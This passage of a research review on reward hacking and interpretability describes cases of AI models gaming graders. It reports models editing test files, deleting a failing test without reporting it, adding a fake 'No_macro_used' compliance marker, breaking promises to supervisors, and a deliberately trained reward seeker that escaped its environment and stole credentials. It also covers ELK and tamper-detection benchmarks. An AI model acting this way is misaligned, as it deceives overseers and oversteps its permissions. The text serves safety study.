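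For the cleaning robot, this arrangement would probably misclassify the fault as irrelevant to reward. The reward predictor has to output 1 both for a clean floor and for a covered lens, and it can do so using only the information that no dirt is in view. The feature that distinguishes the two situations can therefore go into the reward-irrelevant groups, along with the wallpaper. Someone who discarded those groups as background would discard the fault feature too.

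The other distinction might narrow the search, since the robot controls the lens cover but not the wallpaper. If the separation worked perfectly, the fault would be in $Z^{A\bar R}$. But Jha and colleagues didn't test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions, and every group is computed from the whole image. The training objective also doesn't penalise reward information in the groups meant to exclude it. The model that makes predictions during planning can use all four groups to predict reward, so the separation doesn't restrict the agent's plans.

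### Learned reward functions that look at the wrong thing

When the reward sensor is a neural network, researchers can look for faults inside it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed their paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, was the first attempt to interpret such networks. They trained reward functions to reproduce a game's true reward on recordings of an expert player, an easier task than learning from inconsistent human ratings.

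In one small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The researchers calculated how sensitive the learned reward was to each pixel in the images before and after a move. The learned reward depended almost entirely on the later image, although the true rule requires the earlier one to locate the goal. They guessed that the network had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. Tests on hand-made images supported this guess. The network output nearly 1 when the goal was deleted. When a second goal was added, it output nearly 0 even though the agent had just reached one of the two.

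This is a learned version of the cleaning robot's fault, because the network gives reward when the goal is missing from view. The error doesn't show up on ordinary recordings, where the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it. Michaud and colleagues point out that an agent trained on this reward would head for any object that removed the goals.

A similar shortcut appeared in Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. The learned reward depended most on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward depended on the ball instead. An agent able to alter the display in Seaquest could increase the learned reward without scoring.

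These flaws did surprisingly little damage to the policies that the researchers trained. In a version of the grid world with two goals, the learned reward was near 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The numbers were wrong but their order was right, so the agent learned almost as well as with the true reward. More generally, for any function $\Phi$ of the state,

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

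leads to the same best policy as $R$, although the two can look very different. Highlighting the pixels that affect a reward therefore identifies many differences that don't matter. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, address this by converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before displaying it. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) leaves the reward function as it is and explains it through alternative courses of action.

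### Inside reward models for language

The reward models used to train chatbots are usually language models whose last layer returns a single score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for studying them. If $h$ is the final list of activations and $w_r$ the weights of the last layer, the score is

$$r = w_r\cdot h + b_r$$

Each component of the network adds something to $h$, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. These contributions are easy to compute but turned out to be a poor guide to cause and effect. Nadaf compared them with the results of activation patching in two open models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, a last-layer component contributed the most to the score, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching a first-layer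 component changed the score by 30 points. Nadaf suggests that other pathways can compensate for a late component, whereas later layers can't replace what an early one supplies. Each average comes from only three pairs of responses, which is enough to show that the two measures can disagree but not how often they do.

The library also tests for biases by comparing the scores of two responses that differ in length, confidence, formatting, flattery or repetition. It comes with one to three pairs for each bias. The effect size for confidence was −2.08 in Skywork and +2.40 in ArmoRM, which suggests that Skywork penalises confident wording and ArmoRM rewards it.

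Such effect sizes can mislead when they come from only two pairs. The paired version divides the average difference in score by the spread of the differences. Differences of 1.0 and 1.1 points give about 15, while differences of 1 and 3 points give 1.4, although the second average is nearly twice as large. The tests show how a model ranked those particular responses and can suggest which biases deserve a larger study, but they don't establish a general bias, as Nadaf acknowledges. They also don't show anything about internal representations, because they use only the scores.

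Steering gave cleaner results. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging, and added them to Skywork's activations. The score rose linearly, with a slope between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with $w_r$ in all six cases. The formula for the score implies that adding directions of equal length near the output produces a constant ratio of this kind, so the experiment may add little to the alignment figures. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet they raised the score by similar amounts, so their directions probably share a component unrelated to either concept.

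Organising the analysis around $w_r$ creates a particular problem for finding faults. If a reward model gives the same score to a good response and to a bad one that fools it, then

$$w_r\cdot(h_{\text{good}} - h_{\text{fooled}}) = 0$$

The overall difference between the two sets of activations has no effect on the score. Nadaf proposes ranking the features of a sparse autoencoder by their alignment with $w_r$, which could put a fault feature last. The ranking would be better suited to finding the features that cause the bad response to score highly.

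### Neurons that predict success

Language models also carry information about how likely they are to succeed at a task. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network on the activations in one layer of a language model to predict whether the model would solve a maths problem. They then removed the network's inputs one by one, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The predictions stayed about as good when fewer than 1% of the inputs remained. The researchers call the remaining inputs value neurons.

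Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematical reasoning depends on its value neurons by setting them to zero, one layer at a time. The model's normal accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 75.2%. The table gives its accuracy when 1% of the units in a single layer, chosen by different methods, are set to zero. "Next-token neurons" come from the same procedure with a probe that predicts the next piece of text, and Wanda is a standard method for deciding which parts of a network are dispensable.

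| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

The model clearly needs the value neurons for mathematics, but it is less clear that they represent reward. Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary and list two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with units with unusually large activations, and zeroing those could damage the model whatever they represent. Wanda's large effect in layer 3 makes the second confound more plausible, because Wanda takes activation size into account.

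The researchers' main evidence against general damage is that factual recall stayed largely intact. Setting the layer 2 value neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the school-maths benchmark GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8%, but accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Answer length could explain part of this contrast. If each word had a 1 in 200 chance of containing a fatal error, a 10-word answer would avoid one 95% of the time and a 300-word solution only 22% of the time. Comparing short and long answers of the same type would help to test this explanation.

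The probe's predictions were only moderately good. Given only the question, it ranked a solved problem above an unsolved one 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 62% when ranking by question length. Xu and colleagues also identified "dopamine neurons", which respond when a reasoning step makes success more or less likely. Using these neurons to choose among four possible next steps gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

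These experiments don't separate observed reward from true reward. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one earned 0, so a neuron that tracks whether an answer is correct would behave identically to one that tracks whether it will earn the point. Telling them apart would require questions where the answer key is wrong, a case that belongs with the work on how language models represent their graders.

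### A test for a fault feature

A convincing test has to hold the observed reward constant. The robot receives 1 point in every situation below, so a probe can't succeed by reading the predicted reward.

| Situation | Floor | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered lens, lights on or off | Clean | Train the probe |
| Covered lens | Clean | Train the probe |
| Covered lens | Dirty | Train the probe |
| Facing a bare wall | Clean | Train the probe |
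| Facing a bare wall | Dirty | Train the probe |
| Photograph of a clean floor taped over the camera | Clean | Test only |
| Photograph of a clean floor taped over the camera | Dirty | Test only |

The covered lens and the bare wall each appear with both clean and dirty floors, because otherwise the probe could learn to detect darkness or walls. To pick out the dirty floors, the probe has to use the model's stored information about the floor. Among situations that all receive 1 point, a dirty floor means that the camera has missed the dirt. Without the clean floors hidden from the camera, the probe would detect only that the camera can't see the floor. That could still be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that the model represents the floor as dirty.

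The photograph tests whether the feature extends to a new kind of fault. Testing on new images of a covered lens would be much easier and much less informative, because even thousands of them show only one kind of fault. If several kinds are available, researchers can hold out each in turn.

The last part is an intervention. It requires a world where whether the floor is clean or dirty has consequences, because otherwise the model may have come to represent both floors the same way. Suppose the cover sometimes slips and the robot can spend a step pressing it back into place. Researchers could then change the feature from "dirty" to "clean" while the lens is covered and continue the imagined rollout until the cover slips. The decoder should produce a clean floor, and the reward head should keep predicting 1 point. If the robot's behaviour depends on the feature, the actor should also become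 less likely to press the cover back. Random edits of the same size should not have these effects.

The studies in this section meet different parts of the test:

| Study | Equal reward, different outcomes | New kinds of fault | Intervention on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Yes, but they compared outputs only | No | No, they edited the input images |
| Zhang | No | No | Yes, without random directions for comparison |
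| Liu and Chen | No reward involved | No, though the edits extended to changes in two velocity components | Yes, with random and wrong-target edits for comparison |
| Nijjer | No, successes and failures paid differently | No | No, retrained the actor with the world model frozen |
| Jha and colleagues | Equal reward, but the outcome was also the same | No | No |
| Nadaf | No, the responses had different scores | No | Yes, on one pair for each quality |
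| Xu and colleagues | No, correct and incorrect answers earned different rewards | No | Yes, compared with several other choices of neurons |

A complete test would mostly combine existing methods. Osei's cleaning grid world would be a convenient place to start, because a cell with dirt hidden under a rug earns the same reward as a clean one, and the simulator records which cells are actually clean. Osei's agent had no world model, so one would have to be added. Covered cells would also have to be unmarked in the agent's input, so that the agent had to remember where the dirt was. Adding a second and third hiding place would provide faults to hold out.

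## Language models that learn what their graders reward

A language model in training usually has no reward head that a researcher could read. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, an answer key or a second language model with a marking scheme. It is a reward sensor, like the cleaning robot's camera, and can also have blind spots. Anything the model learns about these blind spots has to be in the activations that produce its answers. Researchers have already found information there about how likely an answer is to succeed.

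In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a grader deliberately designed to check only part of each answer. Each prompt gives a table that replaces the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits. The model has to apply the table to six digits and write out the resulting twelve, but the grader checks only the format and the last two digits. If a model gets each replacement right 90% of the time, independently, it earns the reward 90% of the time but is fully correct only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time. A model that works out the last pair and fills in the rest at random earns just as much and is almost never fully correct. Training could produce this behavior even if the model represents nothing about its grader, because neglecting the first five replacements never lowers its reward.

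Language models can also learn about a fault in a way that the robot can't, by reading about it.

### A model that read about its grader's faults

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) invented 52 biases for reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and for poems that refer to themselves. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that presented these biases as research findings, then trained it to exploit most of the biases, but held a few back. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing when asked.

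The model also exploited the held-out biases. Training had never rewarded it for exploiting these, so separately reinforced habits can't explain the result. The model had learned something closer to a general rule, to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, and it applied this rule to biases it had encountered only in the documents. A cleaning robot would do the same if it had practised covering its lens, then read that bare walls also earn points and parked in front of one.

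The researchers supplied both the knowledge of the faults and the first rewards for exploiting them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can combine the two, but not that ordinary training would produce either.

Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could study its weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Sparse autoencoders were one of the techniques that helped. Auditors could see which features were active when the model behaved oddly, then look at other texts that activated those features, which led them to the documents about reward models. A search of the training data could lead to the same documents, so it's unclear from this exercise how much the autoencoders added.

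A feature that responds to descriptions of a reward model's biases, and is also active while the language model exploits one, comes close to representing the bias as a fault. But this language model had read many documents that explicitly described these preferences as biases, so such a feature was to be expected. A model that discovers a blind spot by trial and error would have no such text to learn from.

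### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that serves the developers behaves the same as one that serves the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which behaviour depends causally on such beliefs. A model may seek reward in this sense on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

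Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect it is being tested. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers instead finetuned models on sets of about 4,600 synthetic documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, that described a world in which the grader had those preferences.

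The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, because a model that read about such behaviour might copy it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing the Claude models' tendency to hack rewards, without demonstrating it, can make a model hack more or less often.

Most of the beliefs concerned neutral choices in Python style, such as whether to build a list with a compact "comprehension" or an explicit loop, and whether to use single or double quotes. At first the researchers gave a model the preference of only one party. This failed because a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership also changed its style after reading that European Union law favoured comprehensions, having inferred that the leadership must approve of the law. A model that serves users might similarly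 adopt the grader's style, assuming that users like it too.

A simple model shows why, and how to fix it. Let $x_G$ be 1 if the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it prefers loops, and let $x_D$ be the same for another party, such as the users. Suppose that the probability $P$ of writing a comprehension follows

$$\operatorname{logit} P = b + g\,x_G + d\,x_D, \qquad \operatorname{logit} P = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

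where $g$ and $d$ are the weights that the model gives to the two parties and $b$ is its habit. If the model assumes that the users agree with the grader, reversing the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by $2(g+d)$. That is 2 for a pure reward-seeker with $g=1$ and $d=0$, but also for a model that cares only about users. If the documents instead state that the two disagree, reversing both preferences shifts the log-odds by $2(g-d)$, which is 2 for the reward-seeker and −2 for the user's model.

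This is the design Højmark and colleagues adopted. They finetune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a certain feature and another party prefers its opposite, and a second copy on the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the first and second copies' code has the feature, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithmic scale keeps features comparable even when one is already very common or very rare. For example, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 90% to 96%. The estimated rates include a small correction that prevents infinite values at 0% and 100%.

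### Checking the measure on models with known aims

To test whether the method detects whom a model is trying to please, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for one party, kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained the model on the result.

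On short Python tasks, every version followed the preferences of the party it had learned to satisfy. In the version that had learned to satisfy the grader, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the rate of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. Results were mostly the same on the other three sets of tasks, except that the version that should have favoured users slightly favoured the grader in all three.

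The researchers suggest that this version had learned its aim less firmly, and that the original model already leaned towards the grader. This version had moved towards users compared with the original. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the sign of a single measurement is less trustworthy than a change between two versions of the same model. Differences in how convincing the documents are could also shift a single measurement, but they affect two versions about equally.

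### What changed during o3's training

The main application compares four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairings of the grader, users, leadership and EU law, and two directions per pairing. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

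Averaged over these tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to that of each of the other three parties, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise. It was smaller and less consistent on coding problems with ethical dilemmas and on realistic programming exercises, perhaps because models recalled the documents less often on those tasks.

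In the simple model above, a larger $2(g-d)$ could mean that the grader gained weight or that the other party lost it. The balances among users, leadership and EU law stayed stable, but all three could have lost weight equally. However, the researchers included EU law as a control that should matter little to a coding model. If its weight was near zero from the start, it had little to lose, so the growing gap between it and the grader suggests that the grader's weight increased. The researchers also checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the trend.

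A further experiment used honesty instead of style. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these roles. In the test task, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the coding job only with that tool.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
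|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so it didn't learn to lie from the belief that the grader rewards completion. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it stop. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, and the researchers suspect this is because both made honesty and promises more salient. A second task, in which the model is pressured to falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern, with a small difference between the two sets of documents early in training and a large one later.

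In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that keeping its word would make the grader's tests fail, so it broke its promise. The model had separate information about what its developers want and what earns reward, and it acted on the latter where the two conflicted. This is much stronger evidence about behaviour than any probe in the previous section. But the researchers planted both beliefs, so the result doesn't show that a model would find a real fault in its grader by itself.

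### Models that had already learned to cheat

If reward-seeking and reward hacking are related, a model that has learned to cheat on tests should also respond more to a grader's coding preferences. To test this, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which it had trained on coding tasks where unit tests determined the reward. Both had learned to edit the test files.

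Højmark and colleagues applied the same documents to these models and to the originals. On short Python tasks, with comprehensions and loops as the contested feature, the average shift towards the grader was:

| Model | Original | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mention editing tests, and training a model to edit tests does not directly train it to prefer comprehensions. The change therefore suggests that the models, particularly gpt-oss-120b, learned something more general than a single trick. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b took up reward-seeking faster than Kimi. The effect held across most of the other tasks and features, but not for Kimi on the promise task, where one of the style features almost never occurred and the estimates were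 very uncertain.

The o3 results come from one training run, and most of the tasks are short. A model may also recall an implanted belief perfectly when asked about it but fail to apply it on a complicated task, so a small effect could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't apply the belief the documents were meant to implant.

### Grader awareness in Claude's activations

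Belief finetuning shows that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, but it doesn't show where in the network that belief is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a search for such beliefs in activations. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The researchers studied another version of that model and warn that the final one could differ significantly.

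Their main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions in words. For each training episode, they generated descriptions at 50 random positions in the text written by the model being trained. A Claude model then judged whether the episode contained unexpressed awareness of a grader. It classified the awareness as nominal if the descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed, and as exploitative if they indicated that the model being trained was considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

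Anthropic had already sorted its coding environments by the risk that a model could exploit a language-model grader. Most of the awareness was nominal. Both nominal and exploitative awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there.

These descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers also used probes. They compared activations at the end of a plain phrase about the assistant writing code with activations at the end of phrases that added, for example, that a language model would judge the style. If $v$ is the difference between the two, $a$ is the activation at some position in an episode and $\bar a$ is the average activation, the probe's score is

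$$\cos(a-\bar a,\; v) = \frac{(a-\bar a)\cdot v}{\lVert a-\bar a\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those, higher in the episodes that the autoencoder had marked as aware. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of the autoencoder.

Højmark and colleagues summarise these probes as evidence that the model tracks more and less hackable environments with distinct internal representations, but the card supports a weaker conclusion. In the high-risk environments, a language model grades the assistant's conduct, so a variable for "someone will judge how this reads" would separate the two groups even if it contained nothing about the judge's weaknesses. A fair test of whether the model represents those weaknesses would compare environments where the judges are equally visible but only some have an exploitable flaw.

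Awareness increased during training, mainly in the high-risk environments. Nominal awareness increased more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor that checked only the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent guidelines showed the same trend but flagged far fewer episodes.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the awareness

To test for a causal effect, the researchers built three steering vectors from similar pairs of phrases and used them to inhibit grader awareness at every layer. They kept the steering weak enough to leave text quality almost unchanged, and included a control vector built from two sentences about a train. They counted how often the model, in its messages to users, flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, and announced that it had followed instructions.

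All three became less common, and reward for behaviour in these environments fell too. It fell most with the vector that referred most specifically to exploiting a judge's taste in style. Steering mainly affected how the work was presented, not the content of the solutions, though the researchers didn't measure other effects systematically.

Anthropic describes these habits as not obviously desirable. If the developers didn't want them, the grader had a small sensor fault, and this is one of the few experiments in which suppressing an internal variable made a model collect less reward from such a fault. However, the variable concerned graders in general, and the experiment didn't isolate a representation of this grader's particular mistake of overvaluing displays of good conduct.

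Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model, which could mean that the habits weaken once the grader is gone. But when the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the habits and the reward declined while measured grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also affect the habits. Anthropic found no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies when it inhibited grader awareness, but it hadn't tested whether increasing awareness leads to more exploitation.

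### Earlier Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cases of a phenomenon it calls rare. In one, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Descriptions of its activations at that point included a "compliance marker" meant for potential checkers.

In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted the file containing that test and didn't mention this in its report. Descriptions at about a tenth of the positions in the transcript referred to grading, though the model never wrote about it. The model had been told in the prompt that most of the reward came from the failing tests, so some awareness of grading is unsurprising. The descriptions that referred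 to a possible penalty for deleting tests are more informative. Anthropic didn't test whether any of this affected what the model did.

For Claude Opus 4.8, released between the two, Anthropic's activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model considered how to please a grader by doing something other than the intended task. The two figures come from different methods, so one can't simply be divided by the other, but they are consistent with the later finding that most awareness is nominal.

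Using sparse autoencoders, Anthropic found features for knowingly breaking rules in Mythos Preview as it deleted the tests, but found no feature for grader awareness in that model or the later one. Anthropic suggests that its autoencoders may be too small, or that awareness of a grader is a complex combination of ideas that they don't capture as a single feature. The hidden-objectives model was an easier case for detectors that work on activations than a model from ordinary training would be, because its training documents explicitly discussed the grader's biases.

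### Knowing about a weak grader without exploiting it

A model can know about a grader's weakness without being inclined to exploit it, just as a driver can know that a speed camera is broken and still keep to the limit. The model may represent the weakness simply because it understands its situation well, in which case better models will show more awareness whether or not they are more inclined to cheat. The growth of nominal awareness during Claude's training fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a growing desire for reward.

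The clearest evidence that a model can recognise a fault in its grading and decline to exploit it comes from a later model, Claude Opus 5. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic checked 18 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. In 16 of them, the model had found a way to score more points but declined to use it because it considered this "gaming" the test or a hack. The sample was selected for suspiciously low effort, so it can't show how often the model declines. The same assessment found cases where Opus 5 treated tasks as tests and tried to maximise its score from the grader.

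Recognising a test doesn't reliably stop a model from misbehaving either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that often correctly identified a test of its alignment, reasoned about it at length and then took the misaligned action anyway. As its capabilities training continued, the model also gave hints about reward more weight relative to direct instructions.

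Højmark and colleagues found that early and late o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples on some tests. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts must contain such an action without any written reasoning about the grader. A monitor that relies on written reasoning would miss the motive in those cases.

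Models can also exploit a grader's weakness without any sign of having detected it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained to write scientific answers that a grader scored against a marking scheme. The model first imitated answers that another model had written to satisfy the scheme. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly wrote that it had met the requirements without supplying the content. By step 600, a search for phrases typical of these claims flagged 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for a model that started from a different form of training.

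The researchers then told the same grader to re-mark the flagged answers without giving credit for such claims alone. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the first model and from 0.894 to 0.889 for the second. If the overall score is a simple average, each flagged answer from the first model lost about 0.57 points. The grader could detect the missing content when instructed to. The model may not have understood any of this. Claims of compliance earned reward, so training made them more frequent, much as Turner's account of reinforcement would predict.

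### One general aim or many local habits

Even when a model responds to its grader, people disagree about what it has learned. *RL creates split personas* proposes that training teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in each context. A persona includes beliefs as well as values, so a model could be ruthless in a coding environment and behave well in conversation without a single overall aim. This fits the low grader awareness in Claude's everyday use, and Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context.

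The belief-finetuning results put some limits on the persona explanation. A coding persona learned in o3's original training could not already have included a preference for whichever quotation marks the fictional documents later described. If a persona explains why the model adopted them, that persona must learn what the grader rewards and produce it, at least on coding tasks. This is close to what the researchers mean by reward-seeking, except that the model may not do it on other tasks.

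In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an extreme case by training a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. In its written reasoning during these actions, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The checkpoint they started from never made such unauthorised attacks.

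The same model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no misaligned action would earn high reward. The researchers found no sign that it had a goal of self-preservation or sought reward beyond the current episode. Because the model had practised exploiting graders extensively in training, the experiment is limited evidence about models that can recognise a weak grader but lack that practice. It does show that a test without a grader can reveal little about a model that pursues reward only when one is present.

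After real incidents in which its models attacked other systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise in which a configuration error leaves no permitted way to succeed. A model that pursues the score should therefore behave differently in the exercise from one that follows the rules.

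## Tests of whether interpretability can detect a fooled sensor

The test for a fault feature relies on labels. Researchers know that the floor under the covered lens is dirty, so they can train a probe on that example and check its predictions. People who use the robot at home may have only the camera's readings. Their problem is harder because every sensor indicates success, and a detector has to separate real successes from fooled sensors without any confirmed examples of the latter.

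### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of this problem is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos people would like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look as good as if the diamond were safe.

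Christiano and colleagues favour adding independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. They would rather find out what happened from the predictive model itself, so they add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions using the model's internal state. They train the reporter on simple scenes in which people are sure what happened.

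Two quite different reporters fit this training data equally well. Let $z$ be the model's internal state, $a$ the actions and $\hat x$ the predicted video:

$$\text{direct translator: } T(z), \qquad \text{human simulator: } H(\hat x, a)$$

The direct translator converts the model's own description of events into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. In simple scenes the two give the same answers, so the training loss can't distinguish them. When the video is a perfect forgery, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people labelling the scenes ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

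The proposal also assumes that $z$ contains the answer. In the report's worked example, the model predicts by calculating the probabilities of many linked variables. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must affect some of those variables. This argument is convincing for the moment of tampering but less so for later times, because no reporter can recover information that the state no longer contains, such as the condition of the floor under a permanent lens cover.

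The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical observations. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. A reporter might still earn this reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the two worlds.

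Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* changes the question to whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Let $f$ be a measure of how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond, and $D$ a set of trusted situations where the diamond really is safe. For a new situation $x^*$, the method would calculate how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb E_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

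comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in $f$ on the trusted set. A robber who swaps in a replica between two frames leaves the image unchanged, but the image no longer looks stable because the same object is still there. For the cleaning robot, an unfamiliar room that it has actually cleaned should pass this test, while a photograph of a familiar clean room should fail. The main obstacle is that the center did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, so it could not turn the idea into an algorithm.

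### The measurement-tampering benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault problem into four datasets. In each, a language model reads a text and learns to predict several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. The training data is split into a trusted set, where the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted set, where they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome is absent. The detector's training data doesn't label these cases.

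| Dataset | Text | Measurements | Hidden outcome | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A short program in which a protector and a robber alter a vault | Its greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description | A diamond is still in the vault | Programs built only from simple actions |
| Stories | An AI's plan for reaching a profit target | An auditor's findings from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The company really has the money | Simply written stories with fewer variations |
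| Text properties | A passage, with conditional rules for revising it | Whether the revision contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The last rule's condition holds | Examples without rules that imitate the last rule's effects |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, test cases and a solution | The result of each test | The solution is correct | Functions of at most four lines |

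In one of the diamond programs, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, which passes the hardness check. The protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always report a diamond. All three measurements are therefore positive, although the vault contains only the rock.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The comparison leaves out cases where a measurement indicates failure, so a detector can't do well just by predicting the measurements.

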